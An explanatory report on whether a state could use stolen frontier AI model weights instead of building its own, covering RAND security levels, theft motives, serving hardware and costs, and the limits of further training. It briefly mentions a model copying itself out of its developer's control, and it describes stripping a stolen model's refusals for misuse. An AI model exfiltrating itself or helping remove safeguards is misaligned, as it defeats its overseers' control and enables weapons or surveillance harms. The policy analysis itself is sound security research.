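# Stolen frontier AI model weights as a substitute for building AI at home

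## What model weights are and why a state might steal them

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. Developers store them as a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. Weight theft means copying the file without the developer's permission. Only a small number of companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, so a state without such a company could try to take a finished model instead of making its own.

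### From training to a file

Frontier AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units that pass signals from one layer to the next. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit's signal affects another unit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes how training software shows the network examples and adjusts the weights whenever the network gets something wrong, so that it does better. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold what the model has learned about subjects such as language, chemistry and computer code, in a form that people cannot easily read.

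That first large run, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, specialised chips such as GPUs for training and running AI models. In post-training, developers then fine-tune the model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the same report's estimate.

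Inference is running a trained model to produce answers or actions. It normally leaves the weights unchanged. Each request takes some computation, and more if the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, but a single answer costs very little compared with the training run. A thief would avoid the large one-time cost of training and pay only for inference, though that cost adds up quickly for a country with millions of users.

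Developers differ in how much access they give outsiders to their models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. Customers never see the weights, even where the developer lets them fine-tune the model through its service. The paper defines an open-weight model as one released with its complete weights, a full description of the network's design, enough code to run it, and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads.

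Closed and open-weight models differ in who controls them. The provider of a closed model can watch requests, block some of them, push out fixes and close accounts. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can recall it. Its users can retrain it as they like and keep their data on their own machines. The holder of a stolen closed model would have its capability and could use it as freely as an open-weight model, but would lack the documentation that comes with a proper release.

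### The choice outside a joint project

Some writers on AI governance have proposed that several states build frontier AI in a joint project with common rules. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government could detect and respond to AI-related threats, mentions such a project in passing and points to early work on the treaties and institutions it might need. The idea is still a proposal, but under any version of it, some states would refuse to join because they disliked the terms or distrusted the members, and others would ask to join and be turned away.

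A state in that position can build capable AI, use open-weight models, buy access to closed models, or steal a closed model's weights, and it can combine these options. Building takes the money already mentioned plus data, chips and people who know how to use them, but a state that succeeds also has the know-how to do it again. Open-weight models are legal and free to download, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, advanced ones tend to trail the closed frontier by only several months. Buying access gets the state the newest model on the market, but the provider sees its requests, and either the provider or the provider's government can end the arrangement, as the US block on foreign access in June 2026 showed.

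A state could also steal a model's weights. Theft would let it run the newest model, perhaps one that the developer has not released to anybody, on its own machines without anyone else's permission. No other option offers that combination. The value of the theft depends on how much better the stolen model is than the best one the state could have built, downloaded or rented anyway. For a state with good access to the market, that difference may be quite small.

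### Why the weights are an unusual target

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, is the standard account of why weights are worth stealing. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It focuses on weights because one file holds the results of everything that makes a frontier model hard to produce: computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements. It cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Anyone who wanted to reproduce the weights would need all three inputs. Someone with a copy needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture (the design of the network before training), which the thief might be able to infer from the file's structure.

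Unlike most stolen technologies, stolen model weights are a finished product, and copying them leaves the owner's version intact. A thief who steals the blueprints for a jet engine still has to build the engine.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* says that stolen weights would give a thief full use of the model at a tiny fraction of the training cost only in some cases. Reading the weights also doesn't teach a thief the training methods that improved the model. In *Security*, a 2025 talk on protecting data centres and weights, Lisa Thiergart treated the theft of these algorithmic secrets as a separate threat that is harder to stop, since a secret may be only a couple of lines of code. RAND made a similar comparison. An engineer can memorise an architecture and leave with it, but a company has a fair chance of noticing or preventing the copying of frontier weights, because they take up terabytes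 and most staff can work with them through a narrow interface.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* also sorts defences into five security levels, which are now a common yardstick. A company at level 1 can probably stop amateurs. Level 2 should stop most professional hackers who make an opportunistic or moderate effort. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, which the top states can each mount more than a hundred times a year. Level 5 is meant to stop the handful of top-priority operations by the most capable states, and the 2024 report judged it "currently not possible". The experts consulted for the report largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought the level 3 measures would keep everybody out, while others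 thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

In May 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force on reaching level 5, offered an informal guess that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4 and some well below. More recent information is roughly consistent with that. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 on security reviews of the two companies, and two people familiar with the matter put both at or just below level 3. If that is right, the two leading American developers can keep out criminals but cannot count on keeping out a government.

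AI companies also could not fix this quickly by themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some measures, such as securing hardware supply chains, would probably take years, and that private companies lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments hold. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should do. The leaders ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as most important, above every technical measure.

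### The public record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. These cases don't really contradict the later finding, because both files got out through people to whom the developer had given them, and no foreign service had to break in.

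The best-known incidents of 2026 involved stolen access to code and distillation, which news coverage makes easy to confuse with weight theft. In September researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, as reported in CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. They reached private code as part of security testing, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Code can teach a rival a good deal about how a company works, but it does not give the rival a model to run. The same month three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S.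 AI Companies* (2026). Distillation copies some of a model's behaviour by asking it questions, while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

The Hacktron break-in suggests that getting inside a leading developer does not take a state's resources. To steal the weights, an intruder would still have to get terabytes of closely watched data out.

Most intelligence officers would probably say that the lack of recorded thefts offers little reassurance, and RAND's interviews suggest the same.

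Many of the national security experts among them said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so no missing file would reveal the theft. The record is good evidence that no state has openly used stolen frontier weights, but weak evidence that no state has them.

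### What a state would want them for

*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post by Dave Banerjee, lists the reasons an attacker might have for stealing them. Banerjee says it took little more than an hour to write, and it contains no data. It is useful because it also rules out some possible reasons.

Two motives that come to mind early turn out to be weak. One is selling access to the stolen model as a public service. A state such as Russia lacks the chips and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices, and if the stolen model were an unreleased one, the developer could release it and undercut the thief. The other is learning how the developer makes its models. Banerjee expects the weights to reveal the architecture and little more, unless the developer had trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case the thief might get trade secrets out by asking for them. (Banerjee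 adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the secrets too.)

A stronger motive is to misuse a model without its safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor customers for them. A thief with the weights escapes the monitoring and can retrain the model to stop refusing. Banerjee names mass surveillance and weapons development as possible uses. Another motive is early access, since a developer may use a model internally before releasing it. If that model greatly speeds up AI research, a state that stole it could speed up its own research. Banerjee imagines a future model that makes research five times as fast.

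A state could sell stolen weights to another government, perhaps for $100 million or more, but Banerjee doubts they would fetch that much while open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Activists might publish stolen weights out of conviction, but a state probably would not, because the developer could recognise its own model and the diplomatic damage would be serious. The list also includes a model copying itself out of its developer's control, which involves no state.

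The list leaves out ordinary use at home, a motive that matters a great deal to a state outside a joint project. Banerjee's point about prices applies to a thief who competes for customers, but a government that has lost access to closed models, or expects to lose it, may accept an expensive service for its ministries and firms if the alternative is a worse model or none.

With that added, a state's possible aims come down to three, and they make very different demands.

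A state may want the model for a few high-stakes uses, such as cyber operations, weapons research or intelligence analysis. A small group of cleared specialists could do this work with limited hardware and might be able to keep it secret. For these uses, even a short lead over open-weight models might be worth having, since one successful operation can justify the whole effort. A copy would also let the state study a system that its rivals rely on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones. A copy of the closed model itself should work better for this.

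Using a stolen model widely across the economy and government is a much larger undertaking. Hospitals, tax offices, schools and software firms would send requests all day, so the state would need many accelerators and people to keep the service running. It would also need to explain where the model came from, or hide the origin of a model that much of the country uses. A tax office benefits less than a cyber operation from a model several months ahead of the open-weight ones, and it needs reliability more.

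A state that wants to catch up in AI development would instead use the stolen model for research, or train it further, in the hope of soon building its own models that are as good as the leaders'. It would need researchers and computing power for experiments, in addition to what it needs for inference. The theft would help only if the stolen model made those researchers faster than the models they could already use.

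## What it takes to run a stolen model

To run a stolen model, a state must load the weights onto accelerators. Any use requires memory for the weights, more memory for each conversation, computing power for each token, fast links between chips, software, electricity and staff. The hardware could range from a couple of servers for a small team to several large data centres for a national service.

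Suppose a stolen model has 2 trillion parameters (weights), stored at one byte each, and uses 100 billion of them for each token. Suppose also that the thief's accelerators each have 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory, like NVIDIA's H200, and process 1,000 tokens a second. These are all assumptions, because developers of closed models keep such figures secret, but the hypothetical model resembles the largest open-weight models.

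### Memory for the weights

An accelerator works at full speed only on numbers in its own memory. The weights in this example take up 2,000 GB. Fourteen chips hold a total of 1,974 GB, so the thief needs at least 15. Servers usually come with eight chips, which makes 16 the practical minimum.

The assumption of one byte per parameter is already slightly dated, because developers now often pack most of the weights into half a byte each, which loses a little precision. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model of 2026 with 1.6 trillion parameters. Spheron, a company that rents out chips, says the file is about 865 GB. That fits on one server with eight H200s but not on one with eight of the older H100s, which have 80 GB each. With the same packing, the example model would take about 1,080 GB. Eight H200s could hold it but would have less than 50 GB left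 for everything else, so a thief would probably still want more than eight.

Most of those parameters are unused at any given moment. Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, and *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026) lists Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro among them. Each expert layer contains many separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router that sends each token to only a few of them. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a layer has 384 experts. The router picks six for each token, and a seventh block handles every token. The model uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters to process a given token.

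The thief still has to keep all the experts in memory, because the next token may go to six different ones and loading them from disk would take far too long. So the memory a model needs depends on its total parameters, while the computation depends on its active parameters.

### Computation for each token

Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so the computation comes to about twice the number of active parameters. For the example that is 200 billion operations. A model of the same size that used all its parameters every time would need 4 trillion, or 20 times as many. (Long conversations add to this, since the model also has to relate each new token to earlier ones.)

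At 1,000 tokens a second, a chip performs 200 trillion operations a second, roughly a tenth of what an H200 can do in theory. The chip spends much of its time waiting for data, because the model produces one token at a time, and for each one the chip must fetch the active weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. NVIDIA's GB200, a newer chip, can read 8,000 GB a second. The example has 100 GB of active weights, so reading them at that speed would give a single user at most 80 tokens a second.

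Serving software gets around this by working on many conversations at once, so that one fetch serves several of them. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis measured the effect for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*. Going from one request at a time to 4,096 raised the number of tokens each GB200 chip handled per second from 33 to 8,933, and cut the cost per million tokens from $18.72 to 7 cents. It also slowed the answers each user received from 74 tokens a second to 15.

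A small secret operation will rarely have thousands of requests waiting, so it would pay something closer to the top price per token. Banerjee's point about economies of scale, which concerned a thief who sells access to the public, therefore applies to private use as well. But for a small team, the total bill is so low that the higher price hardly matters.

### Memory for conversations

A model stores intermediate results for every token so far in a conversation so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with the length of the conversation, and every user needs a separate one.

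In the example, 16 chips have 2,256 GB of memory and the weights take up 2,000 GB, which leaves at most 256 GB for all conversations. Suppose each token of conversation takes 50 kilobytes, a made-up figure, since designs differ widely. An agent (a model that works through a long task by itself) with 100,000 tokens of files and notes in view would then need 5 GB, and the 16 chips could hold about 50 agents at once. The thief would have to queue any others or add chips beyond those needed for the weights.

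Extra memory can raise a chip's output substantially. SemiAnalysis compared the GB200, which has 192 GB of memory, with the GB300, which has 288 GB and reads it at the same speed. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the GB300 handled up to 2.83 times as many tokens per chip at the same speed per user. The GB300 also does four-bit arithmetic 1.5 times as fast, but SemiAnalysis attributed most of the gap to memory, because the extra capacity let the chip work on many more requests at once.

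### Connecting the chips

When a model's experts are on different chips, each token's data has to be sent between chips and back at every mixture-of-experts layer. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, has 60 of these layers, so the chips must exchange data about 120 times for each step, and they sit idle if the links between them are slow.

Some of NVIDIA's systems join 72 chips in one rack with very fast links. Ordinary servers join only eight that way, and traffic between servers runs over a network roughly 36 times slower. In SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5*, the rack reached 12,587 tokens a second per chip, compared with 4,021 for ordinary servers using chips of the same generation. The rack also used a different software arrangement, so the network may not explain the whole difference.

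A thief without such racks can still run a large model, but gets less out of each chip and has to plan more carefully. DeepSeek's published set-up for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, spread text generation over 320 chips, according to *Mixture-of-Experts Serving*. Each of the 256 experts had its own chip, and the other 64 chips held spare copies of the busiest experts. Demand for particular experts shifts with what users ask about, so DeepSeek recalculated the placement about every ten minutes.

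### Software, power and staff

The software for all this is largely free. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, had 1,969 contributors by December 2025. It spreads a model's experts across GPUs, balances the load, and separates reading the prompt from writing the response. llm-d's *Wide Expert Parallelism* is a public recipe for running DeepSeek-R1 on 32 H200s.

Nobody publishes instructions for running a closed model, so a thief would have to work out the architecture and write code for whatever is unusual in it. The first version that runs correctly may still be inefficient. After DeepSeek released V4, engineers improved its serving performance 100-fold in 26 days, according to SemiAnalysis. Chip makers and open-source developers could work on V4 openly, using its public weights and published description. A state with stolen weights would have to rely on its own engineers, who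 might take much longer.

An inefficient set-up may be enough for a small group. The cloud company Lambda ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a single server of NVIDIA B200s with a fairly plain configuration. The model generated 912 tokens a second in total across 32 parallel requests, or about 28 for each. That is far below the best results, but it comes to nearly 80 million tokens a day, more than a team of analysts could read.

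Electricity becomes a serious constraint only at scale. The throughput figures per megawatt in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison* imply that each H200 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, and its prices imply that a very large buyer pays about $1.22 an hour to own and run one. Sixteen chips would draw about 22 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building can supply. A hundred thousand would need a dedicated power supply, but the state could divide them among several sites, since each group of chips that holds a full copy of the model can run independently.

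A handful of engineers who already serve large open-weight models could probably run 16 chips. A national service, like any other large computing service, needs round-the-clock operators, repair crews, security staff and a help desk.

### From 16 chips to a million agents

If 16 chips each process 1,000 tokens a second, together they process about 1.4 billion a day, enough for about 138 agents using 10 million tokens a day each. The chips would cost about $170,000 a year at SemiAnalysis' prices, which is trivial for a government. A state under export controls might pay several times as much or struggle to get the chips at all, but it would need to find only 16.

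A million such agents would use 10 trillion tokens a day and need about 116,000 chips. They would cost around $1.2 billion a year and draw about 160 megawatts of power.

The use a government might want for its own offices falls between these. Suppose 100,000 officials each use 200,000 tokens per working day. If demand were spread evenly over 24 hours, about 230 chips would be enough. But officials work at roughly the same hours. If all the requests came within eight hours, the state would need about 700 chips, which would cost about $7 million a year.

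### How well the assumptions hold up

Published measurements suggest that 1,000 tokens a second per chip is about right for output. The vLLM team reported 2,200 tokens a second per H200 for DeepSeek's V3 family, which has 37 billion active parameters. The example model has 2.7 times as many, so simple scaling gives about 800. An earlier test in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reached 22,300 output tokens a second on each server of eight H100s, which scales to about 1,000 per chip. Engineers from Meta and NVIDIA later used vLLM on GB200s to reach 10,100 output tokens a second per chip, or perhaps 3,700 for a model like the example.

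These figures somewhat overstate the systems' performance. In the LMSYS and GB200 tests, separate chips processed the users' prompts, and the chip counts for generating text exclude them. Scaling by active parameters is also crude, because it ignores the extra computing resources that long conversations require.

The assumption of 10 million tokens per agent per day needs a larger correction. It amounts to 116 tokens a second. At the GB200's most efficient setting in SemiAnalysis' test, each user got about 15 tokens a second, or 1.3 million a day. So an agent that gets through 10 million must mostly be reading. Coding agents do this, rereading the same files and their own earlier work at each step. The serving software can reuse stored results for most of that text, so processing it again takes very little compute.

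For this reason, SemiAnalysis also tests chips by replaying sessions of real coding agents. It did this with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the H200 in one *Chip comparison*, and on the much newer B300 in *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300*. Another page in the series, the *Chip Comparison* of the H200 and AMD's MI300X, reports far lower results for the H200 running the same model at a slow speed per user. The three pages' figures for tokens per chip imply very different numbers of chips for running a million agents.

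| Chip and result | Tokens a second per chip | Chips for a million agents |
|---|---|---|
| H200, low result | 370 | 313,000 |
| The example's assumption | 1,000 | 116,000 |
| H200, coding agents | 5,534 | 21,000 |
| B300, coding agents | 71,955 | 1,600 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about half as many active parameters as the example, so the measured rows should perhaps be doubled for a fair comparison. Even then, the top and bottom rows differ by close to 200-fold. Better chips explain part of the gap, and the rest comes from software, how the weights are packed and how much of the reading the system can reuse. A state with the latest chips and good engineers might run a million coding agents in one data centre of moderate size. With older chips and poor software, it might need hundreds of thousands of accelerators to do the same work.

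The figure of 116,000 is therefore a mid-range estimate, and the true number could be much higher or lower. The figure of 16 is much more certain because it depends mainly on file size.

### Whether running costs make theft pointless

Sella Nevo, whose team at RAND wrote *Securing AI Model Weights*, argued in 2024 that inference costs hardly matter to a thief. Running a leading model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, and Nevo called the computing power required "negligible" compared with what training took.

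This is plainly right for small-scale use. Half a cent per 1,000 tokens is $5 per million, so the 138 agents would cost at most $6,900 a day. A million agents would cost up to $50 million a day at the same price, and in four days the total could reach the nearly $200 million that RAND cited for training Gemini Ultra. Token prices have since fallen a long way, but most people in 2024 weren't thinking of agents that use millions of tokens a day. Nevo's main worry, though, was that somebody would use a stolen model to do something terrible, which need not take many tokens.

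The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord makes the opposing case in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). He starts from the observation that developers for years improved their models mostly by spending more on pre-training, but more recently have also let models use more computation on each request, for instance by reasoning at length before they answer. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord compared pre-training to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to giving that employee more time on each job. A developer pays for pre-training once, but anyone who wants the benefit of extra inference has to pay for it on every request.

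Ord then considers a case where training stays at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-5 while the inference behind each task grows 100-fold. The same chips could serve only 1% as many tasks as they could with an equally powerful model that got its ability from pre-training. A thief would still pay for all the inference, which at scale would be most of the total cost. In an earlier version of the argument, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord also says that the thief's saving shrinks over time. If training stands still, the thief saves only the price of training a model at that fixed level, a price that had been falling about fourfold a year.

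Applied to the example, Ord's factor of 100 gives the following.

| Use | Chips | Cost per year | Cost per year with 100 times the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 138 agents | 16 | $170,000 | $17 million |
| 100,000 officials | 700 | $7 million | $740 million |
| A million agents | 116,000 | $1.2 billion | $120 billion |

Even at 100 times the cost, a state running 138 agents spends far less in a year than the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading model. Ord's factor raises the civil service's annual running costs from below the cost of training to above it. For the million agents, running costs exceed the cost of training even without the factor. If training costs $500 million, for example, a state running about 47,000 chips spends that much on inference in a year.

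Nevo and Ord can both be right, because Nevo considers a thief who wants to do a few harmful things, while Ord considers one who wants to use the model as widely as the leading companies' customers do.

Ord's argument also proves less than it may seem to. A state that builds its own model, or downloads an open-weight one, has to pay for inference too. If it would run the same number of agents on a model of the same efficiency either way, the running costs cancel out, and theft saves just as many dollars as before. They are simply a smaller share of the total. What the argument does show is that weights alone give a state without many accelerators very little of what a national AI industry provides. (Training the stolen model further would take yet more chips.)

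How much a thief saves also depends on where developers use the extra inference. They can use it during training, by having a model reason at length about problems and then training a new model on the best results. Ord treats this as a separate case with less certain effects, and mentions suggestions that OpenAI trained o3 partly on an earlier model's output. The developer pays for the long reasoning once, and the benefit ends up in the weights, where a thief can take it. The argument that theft saves little therefore weakens as developers do more of this.

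### Actors who need only a few tasks done

Ord makes an exception for thieves who do not need to run a model at scale. Someone who wants very high performance on a few tasks, such as getting information for a chemical or biological weapon, may still be able to afford 100 times the usual cost. A state that wants a stolen model for a few cyber operations or a weapons programme falls under this exception.

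A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives an idea of what it costs to run a model. AISI pitted three OpenAI models against its hardest simulated company network, and reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It had spent five months building the network with a security firm, following many standard defensive practices and planting no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs without human help, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

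Some of the test conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the models a head start. A real company might notice the intruder within 15 hours and remove it. But a thief would also run the model without safeguards, so switching them off makes the test more relevant to theft.

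The $168 is an estimate for model usage, so a thief with its own hardware would pay a different amount. Sixteen H200s cost about $20 an hour. If they ran the model at the same speed and did nothing else for 15.4 hours, the attempt would cost around $300. Ord's factor of 100 would raise that to $30,000, which is still very little for a state that wants to get into a particular network, so the exception holds up well on cost.

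The second half of Ord's exception makes theft look less useful. If extra inference improves performance, more models can reach the level a dangerous task requires. A state could spend heavily on inference for each attempt with a weaker open-weight model, and perhaps not need the stolen one. Ord acknowledges that this approach is limited because gains often level off after inference is scaled up by a few factors of ten.

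AISI's results suggest that better weights still matter a lot. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt on the same network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at a median cost of $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra cut that to $168 and the median time from 42.6 hours to 15.4. Sol's failure suggests that more running time can't fully make up for weaker weights, though Sol might have succeeded with a much larger budget. For a state that wants to break into a well-defended network this month, a copy of the newest model looks considerably more useful than a larger computing budget for an old one.

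## What the weights leave out and how a state could train them further

A stolen model stays as it was on the day of the theft, so its facts go out of date while the developer trains successors. A state that wants to update or improve the model has to train it further, which requires much that is not in the weights file.

### What a thief can learn from the file

A weights file is mainly a list of arrays of numbers, each with a size and usually a name. An engineer can tell from the sizes how many layers the network has, how wide they are, how many experts each layer contains and how many different tokens the model can read. Participants in a forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, pointed out that some files also include notes on the design.

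The arrays do not specify every step of the calculation. For example, layers apply a simple formula called an activation function, and the file may not record which one. One participant suggested trying each standard function and keeping the one that gives the best test results. That should be quick if the developer used a standard function throughout, but unusual designs are much harder to reconstruct. Another participant guessed that reconstructing the whole calculation could take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new features the developer had added. Getting Google's open-weight model Gemma to work properly took a fair amount of effort, even with a paper describing it and a (faulty) implementation to start from.

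The upper end of that guess assumes the thief has only the weights. Participants thought that anyone who could steal the weights could probably also steal some of the code, and that the architecture would then not be too hard to work out.

Once the model runs, the thief can study what it does well, how much text it can handle and which tools it tries to call. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up to the report on weights, notes that access to weights can also reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them. For example, a thief might see that the developer chose many small experts over a few large ones, but would not see the experiments that led to the choice.

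### What the file lacks

Seven things would help a state to train the model further, and a weights file normally contains none of them.

| Missing item | What developers use it for | Can a competent team replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Teaching the model facts, languages and skills | Partly, with public text, its own archives and text written by models |
| Training code | Running the training across many chips | Mostly, with open-source software |
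| Optimiser's saved state | Resuming an interrupted training run smoothly | Yes, almost at once |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks and graders | Giving the model problems and scoring its attempts | Partly, with a lot of work |
| Tools around the model | Letting it search, run code and edit files | Mostly |
| Records of failed experiments | Avoiding methods that do not work | No, except by repeating the experiments |
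| Staff know-how | Choosing settings and diagnosing problems | Slowly, by hiring and practice |

The optimiser's saved state hardly matters. The optimiser is the part of the training software that decides how far to move each weight, and the common ones keep running averages of recent adjustments. Moscow's T-Tech had to start without these averages when it built a Russian model on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open-weight model family. *T-pro 2.0* (Gen-T Team, 2025) gives settings under which the two averages cover roughly the last 10 and 20 training steps. A new run would rebuild them within about 100 steps, and T-Tech's run lasted 9,750.

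Data is a more serious gap. A state can collect public web pages as easily as a company can, but it cannot easily replace licensed books, years of customers' conversations or examples that a developer paid experts to write. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, has published its training methods in some detail but kept its additional training data secret. This suggests that Cursor considers the data harder to copy.

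Developers now train models to work with particular tools around them, often called a harness. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor research team, 2026) describes training the model in the same harness that customers use, so that nothing in real work would be unfamiliar to it. A stolen model would probably work best with tools like its developer's. Engineers could reconstruct many of those tools by watching which ones the model tries to call.

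Failed experiments leave no trace in a model's weights, so a thief cannot recover them by studying the stolen model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how three AI companies divided their spending on computing for research and development. The final training runs for released models accounted for 9.6% of it at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at China's Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and similar work. The thief gets some benefit from the successful experiments, because they shaped the stolen model, but a team trying to build a successor could spend a lot of money repeating the failures.

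Followers should need fewer experiments, because they can see what has worked for the leaders. Denain and Wu found only weak signs of this in their figures. MiniMax put a larger share of its spending into final runs than OpenAI did, which fits the idea, but Z.ai, which also trails the leaders, put in about the same share as OpenAI. The figures cover only three companies and have wide error margins, so they can't show how much a thief would save.

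Know-how often concerns details that look trivial. While training its programming model, Composer 2, Cursor found that a fast approximate method of dividing numbers made reinforcement learning break down after roughly a hundred steps in a four-bit number format, but did no harm in an eight-bit format. A team that did not know this might spend weeks looking for the fault. Cursor has since published the finding, and a state's engineers can read such reports. They would still lack the know-how that leading developers have not published.

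### Weights compared with secrets

Stealing know-how is a separate operation from stealing weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the know-how "algorithmic insights", which they define as the novel techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. Their examples include network designs, ways of cleaning data, post-training recipes and techniques for running models cheaply. They exclude weights, raw data sets and chips.

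A company's most important research findings take up far less space than its model weights. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, counts it as a serious leak if a company loses one of its ten most important kilobytes of findings in a month. A kilobyte is about half a page of text. Dean assumes that a frontier model's weights take up two terabytes, and describes the difference as around a million times, but the figures given differ by a factor of two billion. The forecast also estimates that about 1,000 employees of a leading company had broad access to its findings and could probably reproduce them from memory.

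A company can protect its model weights well and its research insights badly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 of RAND's scale but its insights only at level 2. A state might obtain a leading company's methods without obtaining its weights. It could also obtain the weights without the methods, though this is less likely.

The value of stolen weights depends on who has them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a weights file gives the thief "immediate, deployable capability", while an insight gives a "generative advantage" that can improve successive models. They illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had stolen the technique before its publication would have gained no new model to run, but could have made every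 later model of its own more useful.

To use an insight, though, the thief needs chips, data and engineers. The same report says that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. So a year's worth of secrets that a state did not already have would help it about as much as tripling its accelerators. That is like gaining 200,000 accelerators for a state with 100,000, but only 2,000 for a state with 1,000, which would still have far fewer than it takes to train a frontier model.

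A state with few chips and few AI researchers should therefore prefer the weights. A state with a large AI industry that trails the leaders might well prefer the secrets, especially since it can already run good models of its own. It would gain most from having both, because its engineers could use the secrets to continue training the stolen model.

### Supplying new facts through search

The cheapest way to update a stolen model is retrieval-augmented generation, which does not change the model's weights. The operator keeps a collection of documents, and software searches it for passages relevant to each request and adds them to the prompt. A ministry could use this to give the model yesterday's legislation or this morning's diplomatic cables, and could correct a mistake by editing a document.

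The state needs documents in good order, a search index and ordinary software engineers. The only extra computation is for reading the added text, at about two operations per active parameter for each token. Training on the same text takes about six, because the software must also work out how each weight contributed to the model's errors. So having the model read a document three times costs about as much as training on it once. This makes search the natural choice for facts that few people ask about, or that change often. (Training on a document once also does not guarantee that the model will remember it.)

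Search fails when it finds the wrong passage, or when the model misreads the right one or relies on its older training instead. It is also a poor way to teach skills. A model that reads the manual for a new programming language can write passable code, but it has to reread the manual for each request and will usually do worse than a model trained on thousands of programs in that language.

### Fine-tuning

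A state might fine-tune the model on examples of good answers to teach it official terminology, a particular report style or more polite phrasing in the state's own language.

Fine-tuning takes very little computation. The hypothetical stolen model has 2 trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active. Half a million training examples of 2,000 tokens each come to a billion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, training on them would take 6 × 10^20 operations. A thousand chips that each sustain 8 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in about 13 minutes.

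Memory is a bigger obstacle. Ordinary training stores about 16 bytes for every parameter: the weight, its gradient, a more precise copy of the weight and the optimiser's two running averages. For 2 trillion parameters that is 32 terabytes, which would fill about 230 chips with 141 GB each, before counting the memory needed to process the training text. Running the same model takes 16 chips. Idle experts take up memory during training, just as they do when the model is running.

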